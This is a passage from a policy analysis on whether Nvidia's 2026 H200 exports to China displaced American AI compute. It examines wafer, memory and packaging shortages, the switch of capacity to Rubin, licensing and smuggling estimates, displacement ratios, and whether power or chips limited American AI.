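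Even the marked-down total exceeds what TSMC can make. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, reports that TSMC sent teams to inspect power supplies and data-centre construction in the United States, checked its customers' finances, and still said in October 2026 that demand exceeded supply. This is better evidence than the threefold figure, although it comes from a company that was trying to calm investors. In April, Wei had said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, TSMC expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. But when asked whether the gap would widen or narrow, Wei said he could not tell because customers kept raising their orders.

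TSMC can do little to raise output quickly. In January 2026, Wei told investors that the $52 billion to $56 billion TSMC then planned to spend that year would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, which quotes the remarks, attributes the shortage to TSMC's caution after 2022. Stratechery also supports selling Nvidia chips to China, so people on both sides of the export argument accept that wafers are short.

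Memory has followed a similar course, with suppliers expecting a longer shortage each time they report. In October 2025 SK Hynix said it had essentially sold its 2026 output, and Samsung and Micron were also sold out for that year. In December Micron executives warned that they could meet only half to two-thirds of their customers' demand. CNAS reported in May 2026 that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, had since said the industry's supply would stay well short of demand for the foreseeable future. On 28 October 2026 SK Hynix told investors that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply.

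SK Hynix counts volumes it is still negotiating when it says it is "effectively" sold out. Signed long-term agreements cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company also has an incentive to sound confident to shareholders. Still, it earned an operating margin of 80 percent that quarter, so it is not having trouble finding buyers.

The evidence on packaging is less consistent. TSMC said in late 2025 that CoWoS was sold out into 2026. In May 2026, CNAS quoted SemiAnalysis as calling it "tight but easing". But in July, Wei said that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He was explaining why he would welcome a competing packaging technology, so he may have stressed the shortage, but his remark still strongly suggests that it was not going away. Packaging has probably eased relative to wafers and memory, but it is still scarce.

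Who loses depends on which input is scarcest. If memory is short, the H200 competes for it with the B200, and over time with Rubin. If wafers are short, the loss spreads more widely and more slowly, because it comes through the conversion of old production lines. If packaging became the main constraint again, Google would be most at risk, at least if Amkor ran out of capacity.

### What would the capacity have made instead?

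IFP says the wafers and memory in Chinese H200s would otherwise "almost certainly" have gone into chips for US customers. Its best direct evidence is that Nvidia reportedly switched capacity from the H200 to Rubin in March 2026. It also notes that about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, but this supports a weaker conclusion than IFP's. If the freed capacity had made AI chips that went to the usual mix of countries, around a quarter would still have ended up outside the United States.

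Some of the capacity used to make chips for China might otherwise have made phone chips, but Apple, one of TSMC's largest customers, may be the least likely to lose out. According to CNAS, TSMC holds capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, including Apple, even when others would pay more. If a phone maker's capacity is protected, Nvidia's orders for China take wafers from other customers instead, many of them AI companies. But if Nvidia gave up a slot, TSMC could also favor Apple and offer it the slot, in which case AI companies would not get it.

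Phones account for a shrinking share of TSMC's 3nm output. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI will take about 60 percent of that output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. As AI's share grows, a production slot no longer used for chips for China becomes more likely to go to an AI chip.

Memory may be easier to divert from consumer products. Nvidia is reportedly cutting production of some gaming chips by 30 to 40 percent to free up memory for AI, and industry analysts expect expensive memory to shrink the world's smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026. If memory makers can switch more of their ordinary production to HBM, some of the memory for Chinese H200s will come from supply that would have gone to laptops and game consoles rather than to Blackwells. They can switch only as fast as they can add the machines for copper channels and bonding, so this would help more over a year than over a month.

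Contracts also limit displacement, but mainly between companies. A surprise order from China can't simply take wafers or memory that a supplier has promised to Google. Customers start booking advanced wafers with TSMC two to three years ahead, sometimes with a down payment, and they typically settle HBM volumes and prices six to twelve months ahead. These commitments are getting longer. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 large customers, usually for five years and backed by deposits, and has already fixed its HBM volumes and prices for 2027. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees a boom-and-bust business becoming, for now, one that runs on contracts.

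Those contracts restrict a customer's choice among its own chips much less. IFP explains that TSMC's customers reserve capacity early but choose products much later, as demand becomes clear. Nvidia has reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output, and can use much of that capacity for whichever chips it likes if it has the right dies and memory. It also seems unable to get much more, since CNAS reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for additional capacity. New H200s for China therefore mostly displace Nvidia's other chips. Americans waiting for Blackwells and Rubins lose chips first, and Google's TPU supply is safer than you would expect given the parts TPUs share with Nvidia's chips.

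The effect on American supply depends heavily on how long Chinese demand lasts. Nvidia can move HBM3e stacks between the H200 and B200 within its existing supply, but TSMC and the memory makers plan production long in advance and won't rebuild a line for an order that may disappear. IFP therefore expects competition for shared equipment to arise more from sustained Chinese demand than from a short production run. A few weeks of H200 production for China would leave Americans with fewer B200s but probably wouldn't change TSMC's 3nm plans.

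Nvidia might also ration its chips by price. The chip analysis firm TechInsights wrote in *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) that new demand from China "competes directly with existing customers" while supply is short. It expected that this could let Nvidia raise prices enough to cover, or more than cover, the 25 percent fee on its Chinese sales. An American company could then keep its place in the queue but get fewer chips for its budget.

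## What happened when Nvidia made H200 chips for China in 2026?

In early 2026, Nvidia made H200 chips for China while American companies were waiting for Blackwell chips. It then stopped and reportedly used the factory capacity to make Rubin chips instead. This episode is the closest thing to a direct test of whether making chips for China leaves fewer for Americans.

IFP estimates that Nvidia had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, enough to last more than seven years at the rate it sold Hopper chips in the last quarter of that year. In December, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China, and by January Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million, almost three times Nvidia's stock.

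Huang said in January that Nvidia had "fired up our supply chain" to meet the demand. By early March it had made about 250,000 more H200s, which would have taken around 4,200 wafers. Some of those wafers were probably started before Trump's announcement on 8 December, because wafers take about three months and any started that day would barely have left the fab by early March. Nvidia may have started early in the hope of approval, or it may have finished dies it already had. If it finished existing dies, the new chips used memory and packaging capacity in 2026 but little wafer capacity.

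Nvidia reportedly halted H200 production around the start of March because Beijing had not approved the imports. According to CNAS, Nvidia redirected its TSMC capacity to Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had placed confirmed orders. A person familiar with the decision said Nvidia had to turn to business it could count on, "especially when there's a shortage of supply for its advanced stuff". In mid-March, Huang announced that Nvidia had secured approvals from China and would restart production.

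### What the move to Rubin shows

Nvidia can evidently move capacity between Chinese and American customers, which is hard to reconcile with its spokesperson's 2025 claim that it never deprives Americans to serve the rest of the world. If American customers were waiting for this capacity in March, some were very probably waiting for it in January too. IFP's conclusion that the 250,000 new chips likely took capacity from American customers seems right.

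How much Americans lost is unknown because Nvidia has not published how many wafers or memory stacks it moved, how many American orders it delayed, or for how long. Rubin was not yet shipping when Nvidia was building the H200s. Its production shipments began in August, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which covers the quarter to late July 2026. An American buyer who lost out in January would therefore have been waiting for a Blackwell chip, so the transfer to Rubin does not show how long that chip was delayed.

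It isn't clear exactly what Nvidia moved, either. The H200 and Rubin use different processes, so TSMC might have converted an H200 line, or Nvidia might have swapped slots on the older process for slots on the newer one. The five months between the halt and the first Rubin shipments were long enough to make wafers, package the chips and assemble racks, so the freed capacity could have gone into those first Rubins, but it could equally have gone into later ones.

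The evidence for the transfer is secondhand, since IFP describes it as reported and CNAS quotes an unnamed person. But the account fits Nvidia's incentives. Kress said in August that H200 shipments to China were lowering the company's gross margin, so Nvidia earned less profit per dollar on them than on its other sales. A company short of capacity would rather use it for Rubin, unless it valued the Chinese market for other reasons. Huang clearly did value it for other reasons. In April he called conceding that market a disservice to the United States, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

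### Approvals and deliveries after the restart

The restart did not lead to large deliveries in mainland China. By May the US government had approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). By mid-July it had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026).

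American officials did not all agree on how fast to approve the exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up the approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

Beijing limited the sales more tightly than Washington did. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese chips for running finished models. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside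 the mainland.

By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, not yet allowed into the mainland.

Nvidia's accounts offer a rough check on these numbers. H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to late July. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, licensed Hopper sales to China came to $2.4 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), also a Reuters story. That was about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. At the reported Chinese price of $27,000, these sales amount to at most 33,000 chips in the quarter to July and about 89,000 in the quarter to October, or fewer if the revenue includes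 servers or networking equipment.

| Measure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2,000,000 |
| Nvidia's stock in March 2026, including new chips | About 950,000, if it had sold none |
| American licences | Up to 100,000 per company |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 |
| Sales implied by Nvidia's revenue, late April to late October | At most about 120,000 |
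| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |

At $27,000 each, the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong would be worth $16 billion, about five times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for those six months. Most of the chips were therefore probably still unsold, unless the two sources overstated the number or Nvidia sold them but did not count them as licensed sales to China.

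These figures also make the production run of early 2026 look unnecessary in hindsight. Nvidia already had 700,000 H200s, more than three times what Beijing was reportedly willing to let in. The chips in Hong Kong and those it sold add up to about 720,000 at most, so Nvidia could have supplied nearly all of them from that stock. There is no public figure for how many chips the restart produced, if any. If the 250,000 new chips did displace Blackwells, Americans lost computing power and Chinese companies gained very little, at least by November.

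### Did Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips?

Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip buyers turn from Nvidia to local suppliers*, that Chinese companies were meanwhile moving more of their spending to domestic chips. But they still wanted Nvidia's. By the end of October, the asking price in mainland China for a server with eight H200s was more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier and over $100,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cites a university procurement result from October that lists two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, more than twice the reported price of $27,000. Buyers seem to be turning to domestic suppliers more because of Beijing's policy than because they prefer domestic chips.

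ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. Their combined list price is over $35 billion, more than ten times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China from late April to late October. If Nvidia fills the order, it may displace more supply than the H200 has. Nvidia's RTX cards have generally used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM, so they compete for fewer of the scarce inputs, but three million of them would still use a lot of wafers.

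### The November halt

Kress, then interim chief executive after Huang's resignation, said on 17 November that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Kress also said that Nvidia's forecast included no such sales, but that alone would have been weak evidence that none would happen. Nvidia had assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecasts for the quarters to July and October, and it made some sales in both.

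The day before, the US government had issued its new rule on chips in overseas data centres to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the chips they cannot buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The rule does not appear to have cancelled the H200 licences, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) describes Nvidia as stopping despite earlier US approval.

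The rule may still have made those licences less useful. It covers overseas data centres serving Chinese companies, and many of the chips would presumably have gone there if most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. But only the timing connects the rule to the halt. Beijing's restrictions explain the halt at least as well, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips while 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong.

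### Would Americans have bought the existing stock?

IFP's test for the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia already had in late 2025 is whether even one American customer would have paid the Chinese price.

Nvidia's falling Hopper sales in 2025 suggest little American interest in new H200s. Rents for installed H200s rose to about $4 an hour that year because chips already running were in short supply, but companies buying new chips mostly preferred to wait for Blackwells.

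Still, at $4 an hour, an H200 in constant use would bring in about $35,000 a year, more than its $27,000 purchase price. Its owner would earn less in practice, because $4 is a typical on-demand rate and large customers on long contracts usually pay less. The owner would also have to pay for the server, the building and the electricity. But a company with an empty powered rack and a long wait for Blackwells would seem to have had a good reason to buy H200s at that price.

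More companies were probably in that position in 2026 than in 2025, if CNAS is right that chips had replaced power as the tighter limit. In February 2026 Nvidia executives said that even Hopper chips were sold out in the cloud, as were many of the older Ampere chips. In August Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, the end of Nvidia's 2028 fiscal year. IFP's sales figures stop at the end of 2025, so they are weak evidence of what Americans would have bought a few months later.

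IFP found American online prices of roughly $30,000 to $34,000, so a small cloud company or a university might have saved $3,000 to $7,000 a chip if Nvidia had offered it the Chinese price of $27,000. Hyperscalers often negotiate discounts and may already have been able to buy H200s for less than that. If they could and didn't, they weren't missing out on chips they wanted. The Americans who missed out were therefore more likely to be smaller buyers, who might not have wanted many chips in total.

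If the $27,000 price included the 25 percent fee, Nvidia kept only about $20,000 per chip and would have earned as much by selling to Americans for $20,000. More Americans would presumably have bought H200s at that price. Nvidia also had less reason to worry that cheap H200s would take sales from Blackwell, since customers were already waiting for every Blackwell it could make. It may have offered the H200s to Americans and found few buyers, or it may have been holding them for China.

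Many American companies were short of computing power, and at least one would probably have paid $27,000 a chip, so sales to China from existing stock very likely displaced some American purchases. Whether Americans would have bought 5,000 of the chips or 500,000 is much less certain. Estimating the number would require private price quotes and order books, which BIS can request when it reviews a licence.

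If Nvidia still owns most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, it could try to sell them outside China, including to American cloud companies, which already run H200s. The sale price and the number of chips Americans bought would be better evidence of American demand than the 2025 sales figures.

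## How much American compute could each exported chip displace?

IFP bases its estimate for a newly made H200 on memory. The chip uses six stacks of HBM3e and a B200 uses eight, so the same memory could supply three-quarters of a B200. A B200 does 4,500 teraflops of dense FP8 arithmetic, so three-quarters of one would do 3,375, compared with 1,979 for the H200 sent to China. American buyers therefore lose about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains.

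The ratio is above one because a B200 does much more arithmetic per stack of memory than the exported chip. The trade is almost even in memory capacity, since Americans lose 135 gigabytes and China gains 141. So 1.7 is a reasonable figure for training, which depends heavily on arithmetic, but it probably overstates the difference for running finished models, which often depends more on memory.

IFP gets higher ratios for some other American chips, close to 2 for AMD's MI355X and Amazon's Trainium3 and close to 2.6 for Microsoft's Maia 200. These estimates are rougher, partly because AMD and Amazon report their chips' speeds in a slightly different 8-bit format.

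IFP's calculation only works for chips that Nvidia has yet to make. Its summary's claim that the United States loses more than China gains "from every H200 exported" is therefore too broad.

### From one chip to a million

At 0.75 B200s per H200, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026 displaced at most 187,500 B200s. That is about 5 percent of the 3.6 million Blackwells customers were waiting for in late 2025, or two to three weeks of Nvidia's Blackwell output at its August 2025 rate. The loss is small when spread over the whole market. In Network World's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China*, Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, also expected only a modest effect on supply for buyers elsewhere.

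The maximum loss from a few months of production was 187,500 B200s, equal to about 426,000 H200s in FP8 arithmetic. IFP estimates that OpenAI's entire computing power at the end of 2025 was about two million H200-equivalents, so the maximum loss was about a fifth of what OpenAI had.

A million new H200s would displace up to 750,000 B200s, or about 85 percent of OpenAI's computing power at that time. But Nvidia could export a million H200s without making that many, because it already had 700,000 in stock. The January 2026 rule lets it send China up to half of the volume it has shipped to American customers. IFP estimates that this allows 787,500 H200s, and probably no more than a million. Unless Nvidia sold its stock elsewhere, it would need at most 300,000 new H200s to export a million, and making them would displace up to 225,000 B200s.

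### What if the assumptions are wrong?

IFP describes its figures as maximums, which assume that memory is the scarcest input, that memory makers can't produce any more of it, and that all the memory would otherwise have gone into B200s for Americans. IFP doesn't calculate what happens when these assumptions fail, so the table and the calculations after it are not IFP's own, though they start from its numbers. The table varies only the share of the memory that would have gone into American B200s.

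| Share going into American B200s | American loss per H200 (teraflops) | American loss divided by China's gain | B200s lost to 250,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,375 | 1.7 | 187,500 |
| 75% | 2,531 | 1.3 | about 141,000 |
| 59% | about 1,980 | 1.0 | about 110,000 |
| 50% | 1,688 | 0.9 | about 94,000 |

The 75 percent row matches IFP's estimate of the share of the world's AI computing power that is in the United States. If Nvidia would otherwise have sold the additional B200s to its usual mix of countries, Americans lose about 1.3 times what China gains. If the American share is below about 59 percent, they lose less than China gains. A share that low seems unlikely while Nvidia is allocating its own memory, because phones can't use HBM3e stacks and most of the buyers waiting for Blackwells are American.

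The ratio depends more on which input is scarcest. Nvidia builds a B200 from two computing dies, each about as large as the H200's single die. If wafers are the limit instead of memory, giving up one H200 frees enough silicon for only half a B200, or 2,250 teraflops. The ratio then falls to 1.1, and to about 0.9 if three-quarters of the chips would have gone to Americans. The result is the same if wafers and memory are equally short, because the parts from one H200 make half a B200 with two memory stacks left over. IFP's claim that America loses more than China gains is therefore fairly secure if memory is the scarcest input, but doubtful if wafers are.

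The ratio of 1.3 also assumes that memory supply is fixed. If memory makers could meet a quarter of the additional Chinese demand by getting more output from their existing plants, only three-quarters of the exported chips would otherwise have gone to Americans, and the ratio would drop to just under 1.

However, each exported H200 could displace more than 1.7 times its own computing power once American orders have moved on from Blackwell. Nvidia reportedly moved its H200 capacity to Rubin in March 2026, and a Rubin chip is nearly four times as fast as a B200. An H200 has about half as much memory as a Rubin, so if memory makers could make Rubin memory instead of H200 memory, gigabyte for gigabyte, each H200 would displace half a Rubin, or more than four times the computing power that China gained. This is an extreme case, because memory makers can't convert production that neatly and a Rubin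 also needs scarce 3nm wafers.

For American labs, the last column of the table matters more than the ratio. A ratio below one means only that China gained more than America lost. At a ratio of one, American buyers are still short 110,000 B200s.

### Who goes without?

In one of two scenarios IFP considers, Nvidia makes H200s for China with wafers, memory and packaging it has already booked, and so makes fewer Blackwells and Rubins. Every major American cloud company and AI lab uses those chips, so all of them could face delays. IFP thinks xAI would be among the most exposed because it relies almost entirely on Nvidia, while a company that also uses Google's or Amazon's chips could absorb a delay more easily.

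The delay would be longest for the labs that ordered last, if Nvidia allocates scarce chips as its chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Nvidia fills orders first in, first out, though it may serve someone else first if a buyer's data centre isn't ready, and that it never sells to the highest bidder. He also said that American labs get the first chance to buy Nvidia's newest technology. But displacement depends on how many B200s and how many H200s Nvidia decides to build, and giving American labs priority for B200s doesn't determine that.

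The other possibility is that Nvidia gets more capacity for the H200 and other chip designers get less. Nvidia seems to have planned something like this. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had told Chinese clients it would add production capacity for the H200 and start taking orders for that capacity in the second quarter of 2026. Nvidia responded that licensed sales would have "no impact on our ability to supply customers in the United States".

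Even if that statement is true, American labs could still lose computing power. If Nvidia outbid Broadcom for wafers, Google would get fewer TPUs, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which use Google's chips, might wait longer for them. Anthropic has the most at stake, since it had agreed to take several gigawatts of TPUs shortly before Huang's interview. Marvell, which helps design and order chips for Amazon and Microsoft, could lose capacity too. If Apple lost the wafers instead, the loss would hurt people buying iPhones and Macs, not AI labs.

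TSMC reportedly refused Nvidia's request for more capacity, so the loss is more likely to fall on Nvidia's own customers than on other companies. The 75 percent share is also most realistic for Nvidia's customers. If the loss spreads to other companies, more of it can affect phones and laptops, and American AI could lose less compute than China gains.

### Chips in stock and restricted chips

Selling a finished chip to China deprives American buyers of at most that one chip. For H200s in stock, the American loss is therefore no larger than China's gain, and it is zero for any chip that no American would have bought.

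The same limit applies to restricted chips, which Nvidia may not sell to China but which get there anyway. American demand for these chips is much less in doubt, though, since many are Blackwells. A B200 that reaches China displaces up to 4,500 teraflops of American compute, a third more than a newly made H200 does, even though the ratio of American loss to Chinese gain is lower.

Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) of SemiAnalysis, which tracks where AI chips end up, estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips, excluding the H20 and other chips designed to fit American rules. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. A B200 draws about 1.8 kilowatts including its share of the server, so the total would be closer to 830,000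 at that rate.

The 1.5 gigawatts comes from a model that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, offer some public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Legal trade can also create this kind of gap, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped, so a Taiwanese server that passes legally through Malaysia appears only in China's figure. The prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips.

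*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, independently estimates how many chips were diverted up to the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total on the assumption that authorities and journalists had probably detected about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each was likely to handle.

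That range is wide, and one large case behind it is disputed. About 111,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list are chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had located nearly all of them and that Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of those chips went to China.

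Epoch AI's median estimate is about 470,000 actual chips. Adding the 220,000 from the 2026 trade figures gives roughly 690,000, which would draw about 1.2 gigawatts at 1.8 kilowatts each. SemiAnalysis's figure is higher, but not implausible given how much Epoch AI thinks goes undetected.

An H100 has the same FP8 speed as an H200, so these numbers are directly comparable with the earlier ones. If three-quarters of the smuggled chips would have gone to Americans, the loss through 2025 was about 500,000 H200-equivalents. Americans can have lost at most 426,000 to the H200 production run of early 2026. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences. Smuggling has therefore probably deprived American buyers of more computing power than licensed H200 sales have.

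Neither estimate covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, many of which it rented to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. American labs can't use those chips either while Chinese companies are renting them.

### Would sales to China pay for more factories?

All of this assumes that supply is fixed or nearly so. Nvidia disputes that for the long run, and Gizmodo quotes the company as saying that its worldwide sales "expand the market" for American businesses. Huang told Patel that suppliers build factories because they know Nvidia can sell whatever they make, and that no shortage lasts more than two or three years when demand is clear. His best example is CoWoS packaging, where the industry doubled capacity repeatedly over two years. By April 2026, Huang thought CoWoS was in fairly good shape.

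The packaging example shows that supply responds to demand. But sales to China would leave American labs with more chips only if those sales led suppliers to add more capacity than China uses. If suppliers added exactly as much, American labs would get fewer chips for several years, and then the same number they would have had without the sales.

Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC's capacity would start to increase significantly only in 2028 and 2029, because fabs take so long to build. If China bought 100,000 newly made H200s every quarter from the start of 2026, and TSMC and the memory makers had no matching capacity ready until the start of 2029, Americans would have lost up to 900,000 B200s by then. To replace those chips, suppliers would have to add far more capacity than Chinese demand required. The replacements would also arrive three years late, and a three-year-old chip is two generations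 behind.

Suppliers are also reluctant to add capacity based on demand alone. Nearly all of a chip factory's costs are up-front investment, as Stratechery points out, so TSMC can't cut them if orders dry up. Double orders after the pandemic cost chipmakers heavily. Wei admitted he was "very nervous" about TSMC's planned spending for 2026 and said that getting it wrong would be a disaster for the company. Memory makers are wary for the same reason. CNAS reports that SK Hynix's chief executive thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030, well beyond Huang's two or three years.

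Stratechery argues that only the threat of losing business to Samsung or Intel would persuade TSMC to invest more, because TSMC has already heard its customers' pleas and chosen to let them bear the risk of a shortage. That may go too far, since TSMC raised its investment by 37 percent in 2025 and planned a further increase of about 32 percent for 2026. But those increases followed a huge rise in American demand. Chinese companies had ordered two million H200s by January 2026, worth about $54 billion at $27,000 each, while Huang was forecasting at least $1 trillion in Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027. Adding 5 percent to orders that TSMC already couldn't fill would hardly have changed its plans.

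Chinese orders were also a poor basis for a factory that takes years to build. Days after Trump announced the H200 sales, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the Chinese were turning the chips down (Bloomberg, *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says*, 2025). A Reuters source said Nvidia's plan for new capacity depended entirely on government approval. *Nvidia secures license for H200 chip sale to China* (Ma, 2026) reports that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its February 2026 sales forecast, citing regulatory uncertainty.

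Nvidia reportedly demanded full payment in advance from Chinese buyers. It denied this, saying that it would never make customers pay for products they did not receive (Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026)). Nanos and colleagues report that by December 2026 banks had also grown cautious and had put loans on hold for Southeast Asian data-centre projects with Chinese tenants.

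Nvidia's argument would be stronger if it had dependable access to China for a decade. TSMC's greatest fear is a collapse in American AI spending, and a second large market with different customers would make building a new fab less risky. Americans could also use some of that fab's capacity whenever Chinese demand was weak. But the H200 licences did not provide dependable access, because the American and Chinese governments could each stop the trade at any time, and both had done so. Even over five years, supply would probably have responded too little to these orders for Americans to regain the computing power they had lost.

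## Has electricity or chip supply been holding back American AI?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether American companies had enough electricity to run more chips, because the companies rarely publish how many chips or how much powered space they have. Chips in storage and long waits for grid connections suggest a shortage of power. Signs of a chip shortage include order backlogs, rising rents and empty buildings that already have power.

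### How to read the signs

A company may have chips in storage because it lacks electricity, construction is behind schedule, a network switch is missing or the chips arrived last week.

Grid queues are also hard to interpret. The magazine Works in Progress reports that the median power plant waited 55 months for a grid connection in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. But those waits are for power plants, not data centres, and a plant that secures a connection may never be built. *US Grid Constraints*, a SemiAnalysis study by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), reports that developers in the area served by PJM, the largest American grid operator, have dropped about 24 gigawatts of projects since 2020 after signing connection agreements. The main reasons were permitting problems, late equipment and failed financing.

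Order backlogs can exaggerate a chip shortage if customers order more than they need. A company may also order chips for a building that opens next year, so it can have a long backlog of chip orders and a shortage of power at the same time.

A shortage of either chips or power would raise rents for chips that are already plugged in, so rising rents alone don't show which is short. CNAS reports that renting an H100 cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, and that B200 rents rose about 15 percent between January and mid-March. Comparing rents with sales of new chips is more informative. If power is short, rents should rise while new chips go unsold, because buyers have nowhere to put them. H200 rents and sales followed this pattern in 2025, but the same thing would have happened if buyers were waiting for Blackwell.

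Data centre buildings with power but no chips are the most direct sign of a chip shortage, but some buildings are partly empty at any given time. Operators fill data centres gradually and often request a bigger grid connection than they first need, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA). An older building may also be unable to cool or power the newest racks. The IEA found that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025.

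How companies treat old servers may be better evidence of which is scarce. An old server does less computing per watt, so a company short of power would want to replace it, while a company short of chips would keep it. CNAS reports that Meta has chosen to keep some older data centres running longer than planned because it can't buy new servers fast enough. Meta therefore seems to have been short of hardware, at least in that part of its business.

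Most of the remaining evidence comes from executives, who have reasons to blame one shortage or the other. A speaker on a Latitude Media podcast had no doubt that power was a bottleneck, but warned that it could become "a comfortable scapegoat" for companies whose growth disappoints.

### What executives named as the bottleneck

The table lists dated statements that name a particular shortage. Those from February and March 2026 come from an appendix to CNAS's study.

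| Date | Speaker | Shortage or delay named |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Finished buildings close to power |
| 15 January 2026 | C.C. Wei, TSMC | TSMC's wafers |
| 5 February 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Chips |
| 24 March 2026 | Brad Lightcap, OpenAI | Memory |
| 24 March 2026 | Natarajan Ramachandran, Broadcom | TSMC's production capacity |
| July 2026 | C.C. Wei, TSMC | Packaging |
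| August 2026 | Murthy Grandhi, GlobalData | Power |
| 28 October 2026 | Amy Hood, Microsoft | Late capacity from other companies |

The evidence that electricity was the main limit on American AI in 2024 and most of 2025 is weaker than usually suggested. CNAS says power was the most common limit in those two years, but the only source it cites for this is CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from March 2025. That paper calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing power, but it starts from this premise rather than testing it. Because it was published in March, it also can't show what happened during the rest of the year.

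Other warnings from around that time were about the future. Anthropic forecast in 2025 that American AI would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028 and said the country's energy system was not equipped for such growth. An earlier IFP report named new power capacity as the main technological barrier to building 5-gigawatt clusters within five years. Both warnings could be right even if there was enough power to run every available chip in 2025.

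The clearest case of a company saying that power was already holding it back is a November 2025 remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Techzine's *Satya Nadella* quotes him as calling power the company's biggest issue and describing "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". Techzine reports that Microsoft already had such chips, but in the quoted sentence Nadella was describing what may happen if a company can't get "the builds done fast enough close to power". He was therefore talking about finished buildings as well as electricity, and Microsoft could have been short of buildings in a place with plenty of power, where a new power station would not have helped.

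Two months later, Wei said that the bottleneck was TSMC's wafers, not power. In remarks quoted by Stratechery, he said he had raised the question with a cloud company that buys from one of TSMC's customers. The company told him it had begun planning its power supply five or six years earlier and asked him to solve the silicon shortage first. Wei said TSMC had also looked into turbines, racks and cooling systems, and found everything "so far, so good".

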